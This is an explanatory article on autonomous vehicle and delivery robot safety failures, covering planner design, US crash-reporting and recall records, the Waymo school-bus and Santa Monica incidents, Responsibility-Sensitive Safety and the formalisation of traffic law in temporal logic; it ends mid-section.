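# How self-driving vehicles and delivery robots have failed their safety objectives

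## How driverless vehicles and delivery robots work, and how their failures are recorded

A driverless vehicle is a car, van or truck that does all the driving itself, within stated limits, while nobody on board has to watch the road. The hardware and software that drive it are called an automated driving system (ADS). Most people encounter driverless vehicles as robotaxis, which are passenger cars for hire. A delivery robot is a smaller, slower machine that carries meals or parcels, mostly along sidewalks and over crossings. Companies design both to avoid collisions and obey traffic rules, but the machines have at times failed to do so. US law requires companies to report many of these failures, so much of the history is available in public records.

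Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the fleet at 4,488 vehicles in November 2026. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cited a report that the company wants nearly five times as many within about a year. In China, the main operators are Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, which each had very roughly a thousand robotaxis at the start of 2026.

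### One driving decision, step by step

When a robotaxi comes up behind a school bus that has stopped for children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, the car's sensors pick up the scene many times a second. Cameras capture colour and light. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Radar does much the same with radio waves, and also measures speed. Some makers use fewer types of sensor, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving uses only cameras.

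The software locates the car, usually to within centimetres, by matching the sensor data against a stored map of lanes, kerbs, signals and crossings. It also uses the map to predict the road ahead, for instance that the lane continues past the next junction. That prediction will be wrong if a road crew has closed the lane overnight and the map has not been updated.

In the next step, recognition, networks trained on labelled examples turn the raw measurements into a list of objects, such as a stationary school bus twenty metres ahead with its lights flashing, and two small pedestrians near its door. Each entry is somewhat uncertain. The prediction step then estimates what each object will do over the next few seconds, typically as several possible futures with a probability for each. For example, the bus may stay put or pull out, and a child may run across the road.

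The planner chooses the car's path and speed. In a common design it generates many candidates and picks the cheapest under a cost function, a formula that scores each one. A toy version might read:

cost = (a × collision risk) + (b × rules broken) + (c × obstruction of others) + (d × delay)

The weights a, b, c and d determine which objectives take priority. In a simplified example that ignores collision risk and delay, passing the bus breaks one rule, which is weighted by b. Waiting obstructs one vehicle, which is weighted by c, if the prediction software estimates that the bus needs room to move. If b is 100 and c is 10, the penalty is 100 for passing and 10 for waiting, so the car waits. If b is only 5, the car passes. But if the software predicts no obstruction, waiting has no penalty, and the car waits even when b is too low. A fault like this can stay hidden for months, until engineers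 change a different part of the software.

Real planners are more complicated. Many add hard limits that a plan must meet, however well it does on other measures. Some newer systems combine several of these steps in one large network that learns the trade-offs from examples, and engineers can't read those trade-offs as numbers.

Control software then turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration, and the cycle repeats. If the car cannot identify what its sensors detect, it may request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. Delivery robots go through much the same steps at around walking pace, but their operators tend to rely more on teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely.

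### Automated driving and driver assistance

Driver assistance systems and automated driving systems (ADS) can look identical from the outside, but they differ in who is responsible for the driving. US regulators separate them using a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers. Under the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's crash-reporting order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. A Level 2 system can steer and brake at the same time, but the human driver must remain "fully and continuously engaged". A Level 3 system drives in some circumstances and may call on a person to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such person inside its operational design domain, the places and conditions in which it is approved to operate. Robotaxis are Level 4. A Level 5 system would have no such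 limits. A prototype with a safety operator behind the wheel still counts as an ADS if its maker intends the finished product to be one.

When a robotaxi runs a red light, the error lies with its automated driving system (ADS), which was the only driver. If a car on driver assistance does the same, the system missed the light and the driver failed to step in, so an investigator has to ask whether the design gave the driver a fair chance to do so. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver assistance system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine incidents, one of them fatal, and an estimated 2.4 million cars. The agency is concerned that in glare or airborne dust the software did not detect that its cameras were seeing poorly, or alerted the driver only just before impact. An empty robotaxi has no driver to alert, so it would have to slow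 down by itself and reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop.

Adding the failures of the two kinds of system together therefore makes little sense, though headlines about "self-driving crashes" often combine them.

### Four levels of a safety objective

A safety objective is whatever the machine has to achieve or avoid, and it exists at four levels. The law imposes duties. The maker writes requirements for its engineers. The software's objective is, in effect, the weights of its cost function or what its network has learned from examples. The fourth level is the measure used to judge results, such as collisions per million miles or traffic citations.

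The legal requirements are patchy. American states write the traffic rules, while federal law forbids defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety but sets no driving test for an ADS. The federal regulatory agenda, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes, lists a plan to ask for public comment on what such a test should contain. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road.

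A failure, for present purposes, is a gap at one of the four levels or between two of them. The examples below are invented.

| Where the gap lies | Example |
|---|---|
| In the law | A city code tells drivers to obey a crossing guard but has no rule for sidewalk robots, so a robot rolls past her lawfully. |
| Between the law and the maker's requirements | The law requires cars to stay stopped until a tram closes its doors. The maker's requirement is only "stop for trams". |
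| Between the requirements and the software | The requirement is 1.5 metres of room for cyclists, but the cost function puts so high a price on delay that a late car squeezes by at one metre. |
| In what the software has learned | Every closed lane in the training data had orange cones. The car drives into one with green cones. |
| Between the software and the measurement | A robot blocks a wheelchair ramp for ten minutes. Its maker counts only collisions and logs a perfect day. |

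NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a December 2025 Waymo recall involving a feature that kept cars from impeding buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no known problems at school buses until an August 2025 software release changed the prediction method. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and set off again while its lights were still flashing or its arm was still out. Waymo has not published its planner's formula, but the pattern is close to the toy example above, in which an old priority was harmless until its input changed. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions, so a safety score based only on collisions would not have revealed the problem.

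Outsiders often cannot tell which fault caused a failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its cars had driven at speed into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. These faults need different repairs, but the wording leaves unclear how much each contributed.

### Crash reports

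The broadest US source is NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 and amended for the third time with effect from June 2025. It requires about a hundred named companies to report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if it involved a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a strike of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), the same deadline applies if a vehicle was towed away. Companies must report less serious ADS crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or, for lesser damage, if their vehicle was the only one involved or struck something else.

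In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA decided to keep the order in this form for now and said it plans to turn it into a regulation. It expects roughly 5,400 crash reports a year for ADS and 3,700 for Level 2 systems.

The order counts an event as a crash only if there is a physical impact, so a robotaxi that passes very close to a cyclist or ignores a school bus's stop arm without hitting anything does not have to be reported. Several commenters asked for changes to the requirements, and the agency answered that reports of near misses would add to the industry's burden. It also stopped requiring reports of most minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi. The agency can still act on other evidence. In July 2026, it gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions for cars that drive into emergency scenes and block ambulances,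 according to *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026).

Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the system's version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. Readers trying to work out why a crash occurred would want these details most. NHTSA cannot pass confidential material even to state governments.

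Under its crash-reporting order, NHTSA does not ask companies for fleet size or mileage, so the reports give crash counts, not crash rates. NHTSA's public guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, cautions against treating the reports as a representative sample. Robotaxi operators own their cars and learn of a crash almost at once. Most cars with driver assistance are privately owned, so the manufacturer may learn of a crash late or never. This makes a company with good data links to its cars look worse than one without them. Tesla did not report a fatal November 2023 crash until June 2024. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data labelling could have led to under-reporting.

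The order also arguably excludes delivery robots built for sidewalks, because it covers vehicles built primarily for public roads.

### Defect investigations and recall reports

NHTSA uses crash reports and complaints in its defect investigations. Its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes the stages. Staff screen the data and rank suspected defects by how badly they could hurt someone and how often they occur. If the risk looks high enough, staff open a preliminary evaluation and send the maker detailed questions. An engineering analysis may follow, with more questions and sometimes vehicle tests. The agency can then request a recall and, as a last resort, order one. It rarely orders one, because makers usually recall the vehicles first.

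NHTSA investigations are slow. The agency's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives targets of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 for an engineering analysis. The Tesla visibility inquiry spent 17 months in the first stage before the agency upgraded it in March 2026. An earlier internal goal for that stage was 120 days, and government auditors found that the agency routinely missed its deadlines, as Motor1 reported. An open investigation shows that the agency saw reason to investigate, not that a defect exists.

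The maker must file a recall report within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. The report must describe the defect, the vehicles affected, the risk, how the maker found the problem and how it will fix it. Makers can fix software before they file, as Waymo did when it updated all 3,067 cars in the school bus recall. The fix can also come much later, as in a 2026 recall where Waymo had only tightened its weather limits and updated its maps when NHTSA told it to file an amended report with an actual remedy.

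These filings are the best public account of what went wrong inside the software, but they give little detail. The box for "description of the cause" is empty in both the school bus report and the construction zone report, so the reader has to infer the cause from the manufacturer's description of the defect and its chronology.

### Accident investigations and state files

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of NHTSA, investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. It investigates every civil aviation accident but only significant accidents and certain incidents on highways, so its reports on automated vehicles are few but detailed. Companies take part in investigations as parties. Under the rules in the NTSB's *The Party System*, they check the factual reports for accuracy and may propose findings, but they do not take part in the analysis.

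A preliminary report appears about a month after an accident and contains only facts. NTSB's *Media Resources* warns journalists not to use it to speculate about probable cause, which comes in a final report one to two years later. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), for example, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and no crash occurred. The Board has not called the assistant's answer the cause, and its investigation was still open when it published these facts in March.

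States also keep their own records. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits to driverless operators, collects collision reports. For years it also required companies to report disengagements, when a person took over from the automated system during testing. A 2024 California law lets police, from July 2026, send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, so the notices can record some failures that federal crash reports miss. But each state's records cover only that state and follow its own format, and NHTSA wants federal requirements to replace what it calls a patchwork.

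State officials can also act on conduct that never appears in a crash report. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways because the company's vehicles had repeatedly entered active construction zones. According to Rivers, Waymo's recall documents list eleven closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. Waymo says none involved a collision, so none would have counted as a crash under the federal order.

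## Setting the collision-avoidance objective

A driverless car that shares a road cannot meet the most obvious safety objective, which is never to collide with anything. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car on a busy highway, surrounded by other cars. If one of the other drivers swerves into it, it cannot avoid the crash. A company could rule out such crashes only by keeping its cars off highways, which in the paper's words "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

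Companies therefore need a weaker objective. They can list what the car must do and accept any crash that happens even when it does those things, or they can require it to avoid any crash that a careful human driver would avoid. Either way, someone has to decide how much bad behaviour by other people the car must be ready for, which is hardest when those people are out of sight.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

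Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a list of duties. It starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Drivers do this by making assumptions about how badly others might behave. For instance, they allow for the car ahead braking hard, but not for it reversing towards them at speed. RSS turns such assumptions into numbers that software can check.

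The scheme has five rules: do not hit a car from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

To make the rules exact, RSS sets a safe distance between each pair of road users, both along the lane and sideways. Two cars side by side are too close lengthwise but may be far enough apart sideways, so RSS defines a situation as dangerous only when both distances are too short. Each car must then make a "proper response", which usually means braking, or ending its sideways movement if it was drifting towards the other car. If the two collide, whichever failed to respond properly is to blame.

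A car that always responds properly can still crash, but it would not be at fault under RSS's definition. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The permission matters because a car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would block traffic. In a planner like the one in the school bus example, RSS would be a hard limit.

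### The safe following distance

The simplest case is one car following another along a single lane. The rear car needs enough room to stop if the front car brakes hard without warning:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the two bumpers | |
| v₁ | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v₂ | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
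| ρ | Response time before the rear car starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Weakest braking the rear car may then use | 4 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking to expect from the front car | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms of the formula give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. In the worst case, it is still speeding up when the front car's brake lights come on. The third term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by the time it brakes. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car moves forward while it stops. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

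With both cars at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), the safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which takes about two seconds to drive.

If the gap becomes shorter than this, the rear car may keep accelerating at no more than a during the response time and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. This provably prevents rear-end crashes. The cars cannot collide while the gap is safe, and when it first becomes unsafe, it is still just long enough for the rear car to stop in the worst case. If the rear car responds properly, it either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car ahead, and the same reasoning applies the next time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result with KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about software that controls moving machines. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proved that nobody would collide if every road user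 followed the full set of rules.

The proof does not show that the values put into it are correct. If the rear car is assumed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, its braking distance falls to 36.8 metres and the safe gap nearly halves, to 22 metres. On a wet road, the car may not be able to brake that hard.

The braking rate assumed for the front car matters too. If the rear car leaves exactly 40 metres and the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the front car stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and in the worst case the gap is five metres too short. A designer could guard against this by assuming that the front car might stop instantly, but the safe gap would then be 65 metres, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accepted that this is a trade-off between caution and usefulness, and wanted regulators to set the values.

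The proof also assumes that the car has correctly identified what is ahead, which an Uber test car failed to do before it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

### Driving near hidden people

When part of the road is hidden, RSS lets a car rule out "unreasonable" situations, such as a hidden car travelling above a set speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject planning for every possible hidden hazard as too defensive, because a car that allowed for an arbitrarily fast vehicle behind every building could never pull out of a side road. A child standing between two parked cars may also be hidden until she steps into the road. Their paper concludes that "the car can assume that the occluded pedestrian will not perform a cut-in", so the car need not slow down in case she runs out.

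But the limits in RSS can vary with the place and with who has priority, and the paper gives pedestrians priority on a typical residential street. A regulator could require cars near a school to allow for a hidden child running at, say, 10 km/h. The same rule would then force the cars to slow down by an amount that depends on the space beside them.

Suppose a car needs half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If it passes two metres from a row of parked cars, a child running at 10 km/h reaches its path 0.72 seconds after coming into view. To stop by then, the car would have to be travelling at less than 4 mph. With three metres of clearance, it could travel at about 10 mph. With one metre, no speed is low enough, because the child arrives before the car begins to brake. So even for hidden pedestrians, a company cannot set an objective of "never"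 hitting one and still have a car that moves through a narrow street, and it has to choose how much risk to accept and at what speed.

Recent simulations suggest that anticipation prevents many of these crashes. In 59 tests with a hidden pedestrian, *OnCue* (2026) found that a basic planner collided in 28.8%. A version that took hidden people into account collided in 1.7%, and a conservative version in none. Poor visibility explains most of the basic planner's failures, because with a full view it collided in only 5.1%. A full view hardly helped LatentDriver, another planner, whose collision rate fell only from 57.6% to 55.9%.

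The conservative planner's perfect score may be partly due to timing. In those tests the pedestrian set off on a fixed schedule, so a slow car could arrive after she had crossed. When the researchers made her start depend on the car's position and speed, the conservative planner collided in 3.4% of the tests. In a smaller group of 16 tests labelled "anticipatory", with the fixed schedule, the basic planner collided in 87.5% and the version that allowed for hidden people collided in 25%.

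Some designs add a safety filter that intervenes at the last moment. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) compares such a filter with a planner that slows in advance. In the test, a car approaches the crest of a hill with a stationary vehicle hidden beyond it. The planner never needs the filter and stops in time when the vehicle comes into view.

Software can also lose track of people it has already detected. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) shows the driving model SparseDrive losing track of a road user who passes behind another vehicle, then planning a path across that road user's future route. The paper's own system keeps estimating the hidden road user's position and leaves more room.

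### The Santa Monica crash

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, at about 8:30 a.m., and turned left onto 24th Street with no one inside. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV.

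The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, but hit the child near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo vehicle had made contact with a child.

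The car was well below the 25 mph speed limit at the crash site, but the site was only about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argued that the car had therefore probably been speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph within about five metres at ordinary acceleration, and the NTSB has not said how fast the Waymo was going inside the zone.

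NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation five days after the crash. Its notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency wanted to know whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in these surroundings. This is a broader question than whether it braked quickly enough. The agency later asked how Waymo maps school zones, how its cars detect children and groups of children, and what design changes it had made or planned. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. As far as the public file shows, the evaluation is still open, past the agency's eight-month target for this stage. The NTSB still listed its own investigation as open in September.

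### Comparing the car with a human driver

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

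Waymo did not name the model, but the description fits NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) introduced the method, which estimates when an attentive driver would respond to an imminent crash. This driver is never drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone, so the standard is well above the average driver's. In Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, the NIEON driver prevented 62% of the collisions and Waymo's software prevented 75%, according to The Robot Report.

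In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objected that the comparison starts too late. Koopman pointed out that such a model tests how a driver reacts once the child is visible, but not whether the driver should already have slowed down. Koopman also wrote that a child emerging between stopped vehicles is an ordinary event at school dropoff.

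Stopping distances show how much the earlier choice of speed matters. The figures below assume a response time of half a second for a fast machine or one second for an attentive person, followed by braking at 8 m/s² on a dry, level road.

| Speed | Stopping distance, 0.5 s response | Stopping distance, 1 s response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 7.4 m | 11.2 m |
| 15 mph | 6.2 m | 9.5 m |
| 10 mph | 3.5 m | 5.7 m |

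At 17 mph, a machine that responds in half a second stops nearly four metres shorter than a person who responds in a full second. Slowing from 17 mph to 10 shortens the machine's stopping distance by just as much, and the person's by more. So the person at 10 mph stops in a shorter distance than the machine at 17.

Waymo's figures allow a rough reconstruction of the crash. At the same braking rate, the robotaxi needed 3.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to the 6 mph at which it hit the child, and it would have stopped in another half metre. If it took half a second to respond, it was about seven metres from her path when she came into view. A car doing 15 mph would have stopped from there with almost a metre to spare. The human driver in Waymo's simulation, who hit her at 14 mph, would have braked only about a quarter of a second later than the robotaxi, and at 10 mph would have stopped more than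 two metres short.

Neither Waymo's post nor the NTSB's preliminary facts gives the actual braking rate or the distance at which the child became visible, so these figures are only a guide. But they are consistent with both sides' claims. Waymo's car may well have reacted faster than a person could, and a human or automated driver travelling more slowly might not have hit her.

### Modelling a more careful driver

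In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced ReD (Reference Driver), a model it developed with Delft University of Technology. NIEON mainly estimates when a person would react, while ReD also simulates what the person would do next. Waymo says ReD can show how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether, which would largely answer Koopman's objection.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated driver. Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo. The simulated driver judges another car's motion partly by how fast that car appears to grow, as people do. It then predicts several things the other car might do, favouring those that follow the rules of the road. When events turn out badly for its current plan, it accumulates a measure of "surprise". Once that measure passes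 a threshold, it makes a new plan, weighing the risk of a collision against harsh braking, leaving the lane and losing speed.

The model reproduced human behaviour well in three situations: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and a car turning out of a side road without yielding. None of these involved a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden place. In the braking test, the model's preferred speed was its starting speed, so the test cannot show how fast it would drive beside a queue of cars at a school. Engström and others had built an earlier version that dealt with blocked views, so the method could probably handle the problem, but the published tests do not yet show that it does.

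The model's realism also makes it harder to use as a standard. In one version of the oncoming-car test, most human participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of its runs. When Schumann and colleagues let it evaluate ten times as many plans, the crash rate fell to 51.6%. Although a model built to explain people should share their limits, a benchmark for a "careful and competent" driver arguably should not share all of them. Whoever sets the benchmark has to decide how many plans such a driver can consider in an emergency.

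### Blameless but avoidable crashes

Waymo's car would probably bear no responsibility for the Santa Monica crash under the RSS assumption that hidden pedestrians stay put. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* reports that, according to police, the girl had crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard. Yet a slightly lower speed might have prevented the crash. The main objection to safety objectives that depend on blame is that a crash can be somebody else's fault and still be easy to avoid. Koopman adds that assigning blame seldom improves safety, even when it is legally justified.

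The fifth rule of RSS requires a car to avoid a crash that somebody else is causing, such as one with a pedestrian who has crossed against the light, if it can do so without causing another crash. The rule applies only once the danger exists, so it does not govern the speed the car chose beforehand. It would have required Waymo's car only to brake hard, which it did.

The rule on poor visibility is a better reply because it can require a car to slow down beforehand. Whether it does depends on how fast a hidden child might plausibly run out, and the default assumption in the original paper is that she will not run out. Other researchers have tried to make the scheme anticipate more. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the scheme's logic, cites a version called RSS+ that reduces risk proactively.

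A hidden object can also lead to a collision in which neither vehicle is at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car following another at a safe distance on a highway. The leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, which the follower, with no room to swerve, then hits. The follower is entitled to assume that the driver ahead is keeping a safe distance from anything in front. The leading driver behaves badly but is not in the collision. A company that counted only the crashes its cars were responsible for would leave this one out.

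The argument for accepting some avoidable crashes is that a car that crawls past every parked vehicle holds up traffic and confuses the drivers behind it, and if it is slow enough nobody will ride in it. This is a serious argument on an ordinary street lined with parked cars, but it is much weaker outside a school at drop-off time, where children are plainly about and the slow stretch is short. Driving 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 takes nine seconds longer. Koopman thought Waymo should arguably have kept its cars away from such places, given its record with school buses. Waymo had approved this location for driverless operation, and its crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), places the car within its operational design domain.

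Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to decide what a driver may reasonably assume about other people. Without a federal driving test, the company that writes the software largely decides how far below the speed limit to drive when passing a line of cars outside a school.

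## Writing traffic law as rules and ranking rules that conflict

The law leaves drivers some choice of speed near a school but is much more exact about school buses. A driver who meets a bus picking up or dropping off children must stop, even if no child is in sight, and wait until the bus has finished. People learn this rule from a sentence or two in a handbook, but an automated driving system (ADS) needs it written as a condition that software can test many times a second. The system also needs a way to choose between rules when it can't follow both. Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025 arose from such a choice.

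### The school bus rule in words and in logic

In Texas, where several of the Waymo incidents took place, the Legislature's *Transportation Code* requires a driver approaching from either direction to stop before reaching a school bus that has stopped for a student and has its visual signal on. The driver may go again only when the bus moves off, the bus driver signals to proceed, or the visual signal is turned off. Drivers on a separate roadway need not stop. The fine for a first offence is between $500 and $1,250.

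To write a traffic law in a form a machine can check, an engineer first picks out the relevant facts, each of which is either true or false at any moment.

| Fact | True when |
|---|---|
| bus | A school bus ahead on the same roadway has stopped for a student and has its signal on |
| stopped | The car is stationary |
| past | The car has reached the bus |
| release | The bus moves, its driver waves the car on, or the signal is off |

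Temporal logic is a notation for conditions on such facts over time. It adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "not" and "if". "Always p" means that p is true at every moment of the drive, "eventually p" means that it is true at some moment, and "p until q" means that p stays true up to the moment when q becomes true. The school bus rule then takes two lines:

always (if bus, then not past until release)

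always (if bus and stopped, then stopped until release)

In symbols, with G for "always", W for "until", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and an arrow for "if ... then", they are:

G (bus → (¬past W release))

G ((bus ∧ stopped) → (stopped W release))

W is a weak form of "until". The ordinary form also requires q to happen eventually, so a car waiting correctly would break the rule if the recording stopped before the bus moved.

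Both lines are necessary. On September 22, 2025, in the first known incident in the recall, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. The car would have violated the first line when it reached the bus, but not the second, which applies only to a car that has stopped.

A program can convert each formula into an automaton, a small chart of states that it steps through as the facts arrive. If the rule is broken, the automaton lands in a failure state. Here is an invented drive, second by second:

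| Second | Bus signal | Car | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | Slowing | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | On | Stationary | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | On | Moving again | Kept | Broken |
| 4 | On | Beside the bus | Broken | Broken |

The same check works on a path the planner is considering, on a simulated drive and on a log from the street.

This basic version, linear temporal logic, does not measure time, so *TR2MTL* (2024) rejects it for rules that involve durations and recommends two richer versions. Metric temporal logic adds time limits. Signal temporal logic adds time limits and measured quantities such as speed, so a program can compute how badly a car broke a rule. Driving at 17 mph in a 15 mph zone then counts as a smaller violation than driving at 30 mph. This difference matters when every available action breaks a rule.

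### What the statute leaves open

Writing the formula is easier than deciding whether the facts in it are true, such as whether two directions of traffic share "the same roadway". In Texas, a left-turn lane between the two directions does not make them separate roadways, but a "clearly indicated dividing section constructed to impede vehicular traffic" does. A row of flexible plastic posts might or might not count as one. Georgia's legislature had to amend its exception for separate roadways in 2019. Under the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25*, it depends on a grass median, an unpaved area or a physical barrier between the roadways.

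The direction of approach is also difficult to code. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that a Georgia incident led to a federal investigation in October 2025. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the Waymo car coming out of a side street on the bus's right. The car crossed in front of the bus near students getting off, turned left around the bus and passed the stop arm on the far side. Georgia's statute covers drivers "meeting or overtaking from either direction". An engineer who coded those words as "behind the bus or facing it" would have left out cars coming from side streets.

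The conditions for driving on after stopping for a school bus differ between states, and even between official sources within one state. The Georgia statute, as reproduced in Justia's *GA Code § 40-6-163* (2023), requires the driver to wait until the bus moves or its signals stop. It does not list a wave from the bus driver, which is enough in Texas. The Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Failure to Stop for Buses Brings Points/Fines* (2026) adds that passengers must have cleared the roadway, a condition missing from that subsection of the statute. A maker therefore has to decide whether its car should follow the statute or the agency's advice to drivers.

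NHTSA used an even broader definition when it questioned Waymo. It asked about any car that passed a bus while the stop arm was out or while the bus was preparing to load, for instance as the arm began to extend. It also asked what criteria allowed the car or a remote assistant to decide to proceed despite a stopped bus. A correct formula gives no protection if someone supplies false information, as a remote assistant did in Austin in January 2026 by answering that a bus had no active signals.

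A maker can settle most of these doubts by adopting the strictest reading everywhere, so that the car stops whichever direction it is coming from and waits until the signals are off and the road is clear. The car will then wait longer than some states require, and it may be in somebody's way while it does.

### Translating a whole traffic code

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll called traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". They found that nobody had yet published a consistent machine-readable set for even one kind of driving. They studied the law on dual carriageways and wrote its rules by hand in linear temporal logic. Other researchers have done the same for intersections, interstates and overtaking.

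Language models could speed up this work. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) applied them to the Virginia driving code. Earlier researchers had found that 114 of the code's 207 numbered sections apply to automated driving and had written formulas for six of those, leaving 108 sections that average 273 words each.

The method uses two language models, each at a low and a high setting for randomness, to produce four candidate formulas per section. A program converts the candidates into automata and searches for short drives that some of them allow and others forbid. Another run of a language model compares those drives with the text of the law and gives feedback, which the two original models use to revise their formulas. The cycle repeats until the candidates agree.

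Without any revision, all four candidates had the same meaning for only 25% of the Virginia sections, compared with 86.7% of a set of short robot instructions. Some of the gap is model error, but much of it is probably because a long legal paragraph can be read in many ways.

After revision, the candidates converged for 107 sections, although one of the resulting formulas forbade nothing. For each of the other 106, the researchers took the shortest drive that the formula forbids and judged whether the law forbids it too. They found that it did in 89 cases. A formula can be right about one forbidden drive and wrong about others, so the number of fully correct formulas may be well below 89.

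The method produced the right "until" pattern for some sections, including Virginia's on school buses. Its main weakness was that the formulas could use only a list of 352 facts compiled by another language model, which often lacked distances and speeds. One section of the code describes several kinds of aggressive driving, such as speeding and following too closely. The resulting formula amounts to "never drive aggressively", which is no use to a planner that needs a definition of aggressive driving.

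### Weighted costs

Even perfectly formalized traffic rules can conflict. If an obstacle appears too close for the car to stop, the car can either stay in its lane and hit the obstacle or cross a double line to avoid it. A planner that uses weighted penalties picks the option with the lower total penalty.

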